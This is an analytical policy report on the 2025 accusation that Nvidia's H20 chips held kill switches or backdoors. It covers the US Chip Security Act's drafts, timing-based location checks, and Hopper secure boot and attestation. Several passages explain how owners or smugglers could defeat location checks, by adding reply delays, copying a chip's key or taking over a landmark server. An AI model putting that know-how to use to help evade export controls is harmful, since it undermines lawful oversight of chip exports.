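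Clipper is good evidence that customers may reject a product with built-in government access. But hardly anyone used it, so it is much weaker evidence of how often attackers would break into such a product.

### Clipper as a guide to AI chips

A kill switch shares Clipper's central weakness. Someone other than the owner would hold secrets that can override the owner's wishes, and every customer would depend on how well that person guarded them. The analogy understates the damage a theft could do. A stolen Clipper unit key would have exposed one device's conversations, whereas a stolen kill-switch key might halt thousands of chips in many data centres, depending on how the designers divided authority.

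The flaw Blaze found in Clipper is a bigger problem for supporters of chip controls than for Nvidia. Clipper's designers failed to enforce a rule against people who had the device in their hands, and any control on an exported chip faces the same difficulty. CSIS warns that owners could try to falsify location checks by rerouting traffic or adding delays, particularly with help from a state that controls the local network.

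The comparison to Clipper mostly fails for location verification, although AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that critics have made it there too. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, gives three reasons: companies could add a location check through a software update, the check could not read any data, and it would operate openly under the company's control.

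The point about data is the strongest. Clipper existed to reveal what people were saying. Timing a chip's reply to a server reveals roughly how far away the chip is, but nothing about the work it is doing. Hackers who took over the server would learn where some data centres are, which could matter for a secret military site but is not comparable to listening to everyone's calls.

The other two reasons are less convincing. Software can contain a backdoor just as hardware can, so delivering the check as a software update proves little about its safety. The government had also announced Clipper publicly, although it classified the algorithm. The company's control of the check reassures American customers more than Chinese ones, since the bill would have required the company to tell the US government about any evidence of diversion.

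Two objections remain even if the check itself is harmless. CSIS argues that making chips "call home" gives attackers another way in, because any software that communicates with the outside world may contain mistakes. Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts also fear location tracking would lead to more intrusive controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes verifying a chip's location, then adds that designers could go further and enforce geofencing. Geofencing would use the same measurement and change only the chip's response to a failed check. Whether lawmakers would take that step is a political question.

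### Hardwired controls and optional software

Reber wrote that Nvidia had always supported "open, transparent software" for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and updates, used with the customer's knowledge and consent. He contrasted this with hardwired controls, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

This treats three distinctions as one: hardware or software, compulsory or optional, and hidden or disclosed. A secret circuit controlled by a foreign government fails on all three, and a monitoring program that the customer chooses to install passes on all three, but most governance features that people have seriously proposed fall somewhere between. The table below applies the post's reasoning to these features, including *attestation*, in which a device sends a cryptographically signed report of its identity and the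 software it runs.

| Feature | Can it stop the chip? | Can the owner refuse it? | Under Reber's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown circuit that obeys an outside order | Yes | No | Ruled out |
| Compulsory licence, enforced by firmware, that the maker can decline to renew | Yes | No | Ruled out as a kill switch, though not hardwired |
| Geofencing required by law | Yes | No | Ruled out |
| Location check required by law and delivered as software | No | No | Unclear |
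| Location software the owner can switch off | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Attestation at the owner's request | No | Yes | Permitted |

Nvidia's position on location verification, the measure before Congress, was unclear. Devdiscourse's headline says that Nvidia urged the United States against it, but Reber's post never mentions location verification. His insistence on software that is optional and under the user's control could mean that Nvidia opposed the measure, but it is equally consistent with Nvidia accepting a check that ran in software and could not switch anything off.

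CAIS Action Fund took the second reading and quoted Reber in support. Its quotation begins at "software features, controlled by the user" and so leaves out the word "optional". The check required by the bill would not be optional, even if customers operated the software themselves. The group has stronger evidence in its quotation of Nvidia saying elsewhere that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

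*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by December 2026 Nvidia was requiring neoclouds outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software. Although this requirement is a condition of sale and not a law, customers who need the chips may see little difference between the two.

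### A factual claim and a policy claim

The statement that Nvidia's chips "do not have" kill switches or backdoors, unlike the statement that they "should not have" them, is a factual claim about the chips as they were in August 2025. A single working backdoor would disprove it. Nvidia was best placed to know whether the claim was true, but Reber relied mainly on the company's thirty years of chip design and its general security practices to support it. He did not name an independent laboratory that had examined the H20 or offer to let one do so, so readers who already distrusted Nvidia had little new reason to believe the company.

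The second claim is about what chipmakers and governments ought to do, and no inspection could settle it. Reber made it in sweeping terms, calling hardware integrity "nonpartisan and nonnegotiable" and writing that building in kill switches would "irreparably harm" America's economic and national security interests. If Congress later required a kill switch, Nvidia would have to sell the kind of chips its own chief security officer had called untrustworthy, and its customers, its competitors and the CAC could quote him.

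Reber's post is modest evidence that Nvidia did not intend to build kill switches, since a company that privately expected to build them would have been foolish to condemn them so publicly. Nvidia could not promise never to build them, because it has to obey American law whatever its security chief thinks of it. By pleading with Washington not to impose such controls, Reber also confirmed to Beijing that Washington might. Introducing location software would harm Nvidia much less than building kill switches, because Reber did not mention location checks and the software would not contradict anything he had written.

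On a visit to Taipei on 22 August, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "put to rest" the question of backdoors in the H20 and that there had never been any (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). He also said he hoped the company's response to the Chinese government would be sufficient, which suggests that Beijing had not yet settled the question. He said the accusation had surprised Nvidia because Chinese officials had for some time urged it to obtain licences for the H20, and he had worked hard to get them.

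Huang also had to reassure Washington. He told the same group of reporters that the H20 was "not a national security concern" and was "great for America" as well as for the Chinese market, according to Space Daily (2025). He also said on that visit, accurately, that Washington would decide on a successor to the H20, which helps explain why the CAC might not accept a chipmaker's assurances about the future.

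## The American case for checking where chips are

American supporters of location checks wanted less than the kill switches that Reber condemned. They wanted to know whether a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia was still there, and their bill did not require anyone to turn it off if it had moved. Their main worry was smuggling, and their argument had little to do with the H20.

### Smuggled chips and scarce inspectors

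CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, estimates that about 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. The implied price of $36,000 to $50,000 a chip is believable, but any count of smuggled goods is partly guesswork. Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By December 2026 he had acknowledged to senators that it was happening.

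Criminal cases are better evidence than the estimate. In autumn 2025 the Justice Department announced indictments of three Chinese nationals over chips sent through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House. In March 2026 the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted that month for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

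An export licence states where a chip may go. Once the chip has left the United States, BIS usually learns that it went elsewhere only if somebody checks, and the bureau has few officers abroad. Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur buys 2,000 chips for a local data centre and secretly sends half of them to Shenzhen. An inspector who visits a year later may notice that chips are missing, or may be fooled by servers the company borrowed for the day. A location check based on response times could reveal within hours that 1,000 of the chips were no longer responding fast enough to be in Malaysia, or were not responding at all.

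The chips in Shenzhen would keep working, but Washington would learn which buyer let them go and could then prosecute that buyer or refuse it further licences. This should deter a company that hopes to keep buying American chips, but would do much less to deter a front company that someone sets up for a single order and then abandons.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore location verification with industry, which gave supporters an official document to cite. The plan also called for closer monitoring in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially those where BIS had no export control officer.

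The bill's backers in Congress cited the plan. Huizenga said that the bill "directly supports" the plan's recommendations, and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, said that it advanced the plan "by implementing location verification", according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. The bill went much further than the plan, because it would compel what the plan had asked officials to explore. In mid-July 2026, a year after the plan came out, the administration had not said publicly whether it supported the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item that the senator's office republished. The plan may have mattered more in Beijing than in Washington, because it showed that location checks now interested the White House as well as some members of Congress.

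### Foster's proposal to stop chips from starting

One legislator, Foster, did want the power to disable chips. When Reuters interviewed him in early May 2025, he was preparing a bill that would have had regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for keeping a chip from starting up unless it was properly licensed under export controls.

Foster did not set out a design, but the general idea is that the chip checks for a valid authorisation each time it powers on, and stays off without one. A chip whose authorisation had lapsed could keep running until its next restart, but the owner could not delay that forever, because data centres restart servers for maintenance and updates. Like the operating licence that CNAS proposed, this would be a kill switch if the authorisation came from the American government, or from Nvidia acting on its orders.

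The bill did not include the proposal. The House version, which Foster co-led and Reuters described on 15 May, required verifying the location of chips but had no rule about starting them. But Foster, a congressman who understood the engineering, had already said on the record that exported chips should have a mechanism that could stop them from starting. When the CAC brought up remote shutdown, it was therefore exaggerating a real American proposal.

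### How the bill changed between May 2025 and March 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is dated 8 May 2025, a day earlier than the press reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is nearly identical. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House bill, including the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists these sponsors and argues that the bill would make existing export controls work better.

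On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill. Huizenga's office reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, in which members call out their votes and nobody counts them. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) lists the bill among those "ordered reported, as amended", meaning sent to the full House, but gives no tally. Both accounts could be right if the members approved the bill by voice and then held a recorded vote, as committees sometimes do.

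In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's version at length and complains that it is too slow. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but readers can compare the quotations with the official text of May 2025.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that implements location verification | A mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
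| Which mechanisms count | Software, firmware, hardware or physical ones, with no examples | The same, with examples that include site audits and timed messages |
| Deadline for this requirement | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Duty to report to BIS | Licence holders report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, with the wrong user or tampered with | Companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
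| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year, after which Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years, after which Commerce may require them within two more |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | None | Present |

Nearly every change gave companies more time or more choice. The wider list of mechanisms matters most, because a company could now satisfy the law without building any function into the chip, for example by having someone count the chips in person, if the Commerce Department agreed. Rehman objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits, so the owner may know when the auditors are coming and can move chips beforehand, whereas nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Audits also need inspectors, and supporters wanted automatic checks because inspectors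 are scarce.

The reporting duty, by contrast, became stricter. Under the bills of May 2025, a company had to report only if it came across credible information that something was wrong. A smuggler who unplugged a chip from the internet would produce no such information. The committee's version also covers a mechanism that gets no answer, because it has failed to confirm that the chip is where it should be. The company gets a reasonable time to find out whether the equipment is broken, and then has to tell BIS.

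This stricter duty may not last. Three months after the committee's vote, Huizenga offered a new text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It says the final rule "may include" the reporting requirement, whereas the committee's version says it "includes" one. If Congress passes the softer wording and Commerce leaves the requirement out, a smuggler's best move would again be to cut the connection.

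### Whether the kill-switch clause came before the H20 dispute

The bills of May 2025 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to study, within a year, "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and methods of verifying what work a chip was doing. If the Secretary found any of these methods appropriate, Commerce would have had to require them in every covered chip before export, within two years of finishing the study. The bills did not mention kill switches, but Commerce could have imposed a remote shutdown function this way about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress. The function would have been meant for smuggled chips, but every exported chip would have needed it because nobody knows in advance which chips smugglers will take.

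The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposed the bill, read the provision in much the same way and wrote that the extra mechanisms could degrade a chip's performance or act as a kill switch. That wording is the centre's, and the bill only ordered a study, but the reading is fair.

The clause that addresses this fear first appears in a draft substitute for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It provides that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The draft is dated 15 July 2025, 16 days before the CAC summoned Nvidia and the day after Nvidia announced that it would resume selling the H20 in China.

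So the clause seems to predate the dispute, and the sponsors probably did not write it to reassure Beijing. American chip companies are the likelier audience, since Huizenga's office has said that the bill benefited from industry feedback. The date is good but not conclusive evidence, because people can edit a draft without changing the date in its heading. The next text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, also has the clause and no longer orders a study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

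The clause seems to have become public only at the end of August, when Huizenga submitted the bill for inclusion in that year's defence bill. When the CAC acted on 31 July and Reber replied on 5 August, the public text was still the May version, which had no clause about kill switches and ordered a study that could have led to a requirement for them. The CAC therefore had more grounds for concern on this point than the bill's supporters now tend to admit, and Reber was attacking something that an American official might have required.

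The CAC's case had a different weakness, which neither government seems to have raised. The Chip Security Act would apparently not have applied to the H20 unless BIS had reclassified the chip. The bills covered chips in export category 3A090 and a few related ones, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the performance thresholds for 3A090. Washington imposed the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 through a separate notice to the company.

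Supporters have also overstated the clause. It makes clear that Congress is not ordering a kill switch, but leaves open whether the Secretary could require one, so CAIS Action Fund is wrong to write that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text of June 2026 still lets Commerce study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use and later require the enhancements it finds appropriate. It also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export control law. A chipmaker that challenged a compulsory kill switch in court would certainly quote the clause and might well win, but Congress could easily have written a flat prohibition and has not.

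### Objections from industry and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster replies that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. CAIS Action Fund adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

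A prototype shows that the measurement works on a machine whose operator cooperates, but it may not work on hundreds of thousands of chips behind corporate firewalls, some of them belonging to people who want it to fail. In a joint letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations therefore asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" first. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. That criticism seems right, if incomplete. The bill also protects companies from impossible demands, since every version limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. The June 2026 version adds a government assessment within 210 days, before Commerce proposes any rules. The industry has therefore won most of what it could reasonably ask for on feasibility,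 short of stopping the bill.

In June 2026, companies that track shipments announced their support. Their experience following crates helps with part of the problem, but a chip is harder to follow once someone has taken it out of the crate and installed it. These companies would also gain customers if the law required monitoring.

The trade associations also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks for security, and so could not answer a timed message. The bill lets these sites rely instead on audits, or on a statement from an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips. These options make the law workable for secure sites, but they depend most on people telling the truth.

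The disagreement over competitiveness is deeper. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. CAIS Action Fund answers that without checks, the US government must either let smuggling continue or restrict exports to whole regions where it is common, which gives those countries a reason to support Chinese chipmakers. With checks, it argues, the government could safely allow more sales to trusted buyers. That is a good argument for a buyer in Malaysia who wants more chips than the rules allow, though the bill doesn't guarantee such buyers more access. It only asks the Secretary for nonbinding recommendations on loosening export controls. The June 2026 text partly addresses the industry's concern by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness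 and certain other conditions hold. CAIS Action Fund's argument gives a Chinese buyer little reason to accept the checks, since that buyer would probably get none of the extra access.

On privacy, CAIS Action Fund argues that operators already monitor every chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model, and that knowing a chip's position to within about 50 miles reveals far less. It adds that the data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. Supporters expect the system to run this way, but the bill permits more. The May 2025 and June 2026 versions both let the Secretary verify a chip's location directly and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. A foreign company choosing a site for a sensitive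 data centre would probably prefer that no such record existed.

The fear that a location check is a first step towards shutdown is harder to answer. Supporters point to the clause on kill switches and to the rule beside it, under which nothing in the act directs Commerce to mandate a check that needs physical changes to a chip. Both are real concessions, and FDD Action (2026) counted the rule of construction among the bill's main features before the committee voted. But the fear is also about what could follow this bill. If the checks showed in 2029 that 50,000 American chips were running in Chinese data centres where they should not be, officials would have no means of stopping them. Someone in Congress would surely ask why not, as Foster more or less did in May 2025, and no clause in this bill could stop a later Congress from mandating a kill switch.

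### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 it was included in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the NDAA, alongside two other measures on chips for China, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Senate Democrats were then refusing to open debate on the defence bill over the Iran war and its cost. Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

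On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three, that Scott's was the last approval they needed, and that the text could appear within days. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the measures, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

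As of 5 December, both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill and the president has to sign it. If the bill becomes law this month with the deadlines in the June text, Commerce would have to propose rules by about September 2027 and require the first mechanisms by December 2027. Commerce could delay any stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

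## Whether an H20 could be tracked or switched off

The Chip Security Act would apply to future exports, but the CAC's accusation concerned chips already running in Chinese data centres. The H20's components could probably support both tracking and remote shutdown if Nvidia added new firmware. No party to the dispute has produced evidence that either function was present. A Chinese customer might have found some kinds of backdoor but could not have shown that there were none.

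### Hopper's security components

The H20, like the H100, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Hopper graphics processors were the first to offer *confidential computing*, a mode that protects customers' data even from the people who run the data centre. The mode requires a chip to prove its identity and reject altered firmware. A secure location check or kill switch would need much the same abilities, so their American supporters had some reason to say that most of the technology already existed.

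*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives the most detailed outside account of these components. The researchers tested an H100. The H20 is a cut-down relative and very likely has the same security processors, though Nvidia could have disabled some of their functions.

Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. Nobody can change the key later, and apparently only one of the chip's internal processors can read it. The key lets the chip prove its identity.

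Each time the chip starts, it goes through *secure boot*, which works roughly as follows:

1. A small security processor starts from permanent code on the chip and checks that its own firmware is genuine.
2. The driver, a program on the server's main processor, sends the chip more firmware. Nvidia usually supplies this firmware with the driver.
3. The security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the first part, which then loads and checks the rest.
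4. The remaining firmware takes over the setting up and management of the chip.

Nvidia can change how a Hopper chip behaves by releasing a new driver, but customers decide whether to install it. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so to make a kill switch, Nvidia would have to write and sign firmware that stops the chip on an outside command.

Owners who disliked an update might try to reinstall the previous version. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), H100s appear to have some protection against this, but it is probably not secure enough to enforce rules on an unwilling owner. A determined Chinese company might therefore be able to remove a tracker added by an update, if it knew the tracker was there.

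Attestation builds on the key and secure boot. The customer's software asks the chip for a signed report of 64 records, including cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings. The software compares these with approved values that it downloads from Nvidia. It also checks with another Nvidia service that the company has not withdrawn the chip's certificates.

These online checks are the closest thing in Hopper's known design to a tracker or a kill switch. When a customer requests information about a chip's certificate, Nvidia can see which chip is being checked and the network address the request came from, though the customer can hide its own address by sending the request through a machine elsewhere. If Nvidia withdrew the certificate, the chip would fail the check. But Nvidia could not use the check to stop a chip against its owner's wishes, because the customer's own software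 controls whether the chip goes into service, and customers who do not use confidential computing don't need to run the check.

Some of Nvidia's software products also check for licences. Its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a chip, slows down if it cannot get a licence from a server, although customers can run that server themselves. A company running an AI model directly on the chip does not need this software, so the check does not apply.

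| Component | What it does now | What a tracker would also need | What a kill switch would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device key | Proves which chip is replying | Servers that time the replies, or software that reports a network address | Firmware that obeys shutdown orders sent to that chip |
| Signed firmware and secure boot | Keep out firmware that Nvidia has not signed | New firmware that answers location requests | New firmware that stops the chip on an outside order or when a licence expires |
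| Attestation | Reports the chip's identity and firmware | Regular reports to an outsider, with timings or an address | A rule inside the chip that stops it if the check fails |
| Software licence checks | Slow down certain products without a licence | A record of where each licence request comes from | A compulsory check in firmware that every chip must run |

Nvidia has restricted its customers' use of chips before. In 2021 it sold consumer graphics cards with a publicly announced limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed, though users later bypassed the limiter. It was not a kill switch, because it slowed one kind of work automatically and nobody could control it remotely. But it showed that Nvidia could sell a chip that limited its own performance against its owner's wishes, without any outside signal.

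### Isolated data centres and expiring licences

A Hopper chip communicates with the outside world through its server. To switch one off from the United States, someone would have to send a message through the data centre's firewall to the right server, then through the driver to the chip. Firewalls usually block incoming messages that nobody inside has requested. The designer of a kill switch would therefore probably have software on the server check periodically for commands from outside. Network staff could see these outgoing requests, though they might not recognise them among other encrypted traffic.

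Neither method works if the data centre has no outside connection, because it can't receive a shutdown order or send a reply to a location check. Instructions already inside the data centre could still stop a chip. Staff at isolated sites bring in driver updates on disks or through some other controlled route, and an update could contain firmware that stops the chip on a certain date. The timer in Yuyuan Tantian's article would also work without a connection.

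A time-limited licence would make isolation much less useful as a defence. Suppose an H20's firmware let it run for 90 days on each signed licence. The owner of an isolated site could carry in renewals on a disk but could not create them without the signing key. If the US government ordered Nvidia to stop issuing renewals, every chip would stop within 90 days without receiving a shutdown signal.

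This design would need a clock or counter that the owner could not reset. Otherwise the owner could keep returning it to the first day of the licence. The design would also be hard to keep secret once the first licences expired, because every customer would need a renewal. But a five-year licence would not have expired by the time of the summons.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

In a timing check, a landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

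Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A 4-millisecond round trip allows at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to that limit, even if the delay comes from a slow router or the time the chip takes to sign.

The Institute for Progress gives an example in which a 10-millisecond reply proves that a chip is within 1,500 kilometres. This assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. At the speed of signals in fibre, the limit would be 1,000 kilometres. The larger limit is safer because someone trying to cheat could use radio signals, which travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. At the vacuum speed, a 4-millisecond reply puts the chip within 600 kilometres.

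Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur through fibre, and about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 4 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but the chip could not answer before the random number arrived.

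This protection depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Someone in Malaysia with a copy of the key could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that an attacker who took over the landmark could also falsify the timings.

They also warn that smugglers could shorten response times by using spare fibre and fast connections. This could make a chip appear nearer than it is, because many systems make a more precise estimate of distance from how fast internet traffic usually travels. For example, a system might assume that each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 60 kilometres, because cables usually take indirect routes and routers add delays. A chip 1,000 kilometres away on a direct private line might answer in little more than 10 milliseconds, and the system would place it only about 600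 kilometres away. A server that relied only on the physical limit, which is the farthest the chip could be given its response time, would not make this mistake, because the limit for that reply would still be at least 1,000 kilometres.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to combine the measurements. One is to find the location that best fits all the estimated distances. The other is to start from the location the owner reports and calculate how far from it the chip could be in each direction.

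Timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to CSET, as cited in a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels 32 kilometres and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay matters. CAIS Action Fund's figure is about 50 miles. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research that located internet addresses to within a few hundred metres, but a system for policing exports has to work even if owners try to mislead it.

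Officials could tell Malaysia from China even with an error of 20 or 50 miles, but they could not reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or see who was renting a chip. CSET's researchers judged tracking methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner, one of the researchers, writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria, while satellite positioning failed on security.

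The timing checks American legislators had in mind would be poorly suited to secretly tracking H20s in China, which is what Chinese officials feared. The checks work best when owners want to prove that their chips are in a permitted place and so have a reason to reply quickly. A Chinese owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could add 50 milliseconds to every reply, which would widen the limit on the chip's possible distance by 5,000 kilometres and make it nearly useless. Washington could still learn something from an owner's refusal to answer. Someone spying on H20s would probably do better with software that secretly sent out the server's network address.

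### What was installed

The CAC implied that mature tracking and shutdown technology was probably already in the H20. heise, reporting on the summons, knew of no confirmation that such technology existed. Avellar and Grunewald described the timing checks that engineers had tried on H100s as rudimentary.

Nvidia could easily have afforded a working system. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. The cost is therefore no reason to doubt that Nvidia had built a tracker. A better reason for doubt is that the chips would have had to exchange messages with the landmarks, and customers who monitored their networks could have noticed.

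The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that Nvidia later developed optional software that estimates a chip's location by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software relies on signed reports that are available only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. If Hopper chips such as the H20 already had a finished tracking function, one might expect Nvidia to have included them. Their exclusion is weak evidence that they had no such function, because a company with a secret tracker would have good reason not to use it in a public product.

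There is no comparable evidence about remote shutdown. Public descriptions of Hopper show how firmware could stop a chip from starting, but not that Nvidia had written firmware to do so on command. Nvidia's denial and the lack of any reported shutdown are both some evidence against a kill switch, but neither rules out one that has never been used.

### What an outsider can verify

Neither side in the dispute cited an independent examination of the H20. The study by Gu and colleagues shows how much capable researchers could learn about the closely related H100. They could read the parts of the driver that Nvidia had published, but much of the firmware was closed, so they modified the driver to record its communication with the chip and compared the recordings with Nvidia's patents and public talks.

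In one experiment, the researchers read the chip's control area at four-byte intervals, making about 4.2 million reads. Nearly 8 per cent of the locations returned a value other than zero or an error when confidential computing was off, but only 1,042 did when it was on. Nvidia has published no full description of what these locations control, and the researchers asked it to explain why those 1,042 need to be accessible. They also could not establish which of two internal processors performed attestation, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

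The researchers found that the chip and the driver encrypted the contents of their commands but left much of the accompanying information readable. An attacker who controlled the server could follow this traffic and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. These weaknesses are the kind of vulnerability the CAC had asked about, but they would not by themselves let someone in America switch off a chip in China.

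Gu and colleagues were testing whether the chip protects customers from whoever runs the server, so they treated its security processors as trustworthy. A Chinese company running its own servers worries instead about the chip itself. Attestation cannot rule out a backdoor from Nvidia, because a successful check shows only that the firmware is a version Nvidia approved. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in that version, the chip would still pass.

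Testing can expose a hidden shutdown command only if the laboratory happens to send it. If the command contains a secret 128-bit number, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A laboratory trying a billion values a second would need, on average, more than 10²¹ years to find the right one.

Reviewing the source code would help much more, because engineers could look for the instructions that respond to such a command without guessing the number. They would need all the firmware's code, including the parts that run before the driver loads. They would also need to build the firmware themselves and confirm that it matched the version on the chip, since Nvidia could otherwise show them one program and ship another. Attestation could help with this comparison, but they would have to trust what Nvidia's own hardware reported. They would have to repeat the work for every update, and could still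 mistake a deliberate weakness for a programming error.

A source review would also miss a backdoor in the circuits. To look for one, a laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it under an electron microscope and compare the images with Nvidia's design files. This could reveal circuits added during manufacture. If Nvidia had designed the backdoor itself, the images would match the files, and engineers would have to work out what any suspicious circuits did. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so this would be an enormous job even with the files.

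Imaging a chip this way destroys it, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. If an intelligence agency had altered one H20 in every thousand, a laboratory that took apart 50 randomly chosen chips would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding an altered one. It would have a much better chance if every chip contained the same extra circuit.

A buyer who cannot get proof that the H20 has no backdoor can still limit the damage one could do. A company can keep its H20s behind other servers, block their direct access to the internet and test each driver on a few machines before installing it everywhere. The chips can still run inference, because the servers in front can pass users' requests to them. These precautions would make it harder for an outsider to track the chips or send them a shutdown order, but would not stop a timer built into the hardware from shutting them down.

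## Why Chinese orders stopped and what Nvidia lost

Chinese companies stopped ordering the H20 because three government agencies told them to, and they could not easily ignore the agencies. A company worried only about a backdoor could have kept its H20s off the internet. The agencies' motives are harder to establish, but the record suggests that they mainly wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, that an American official's remarks provoked them into acting when they did, and that the backdoor accusation played a smaller part.

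Nvidia had lost most of its H20 business to the US licence rule before the CAC summoned it. Based on Nvidia's own forecast, the accusation cost the company between zero and about $5 billion in sales in the following quarter.

### The instructions to buyers

In notices that came to light on 12 August 2025, officials asked companies why they were buying H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware, according to Bloomberg. The notices also gave advice, which was firmest about government work and anything related to national security.

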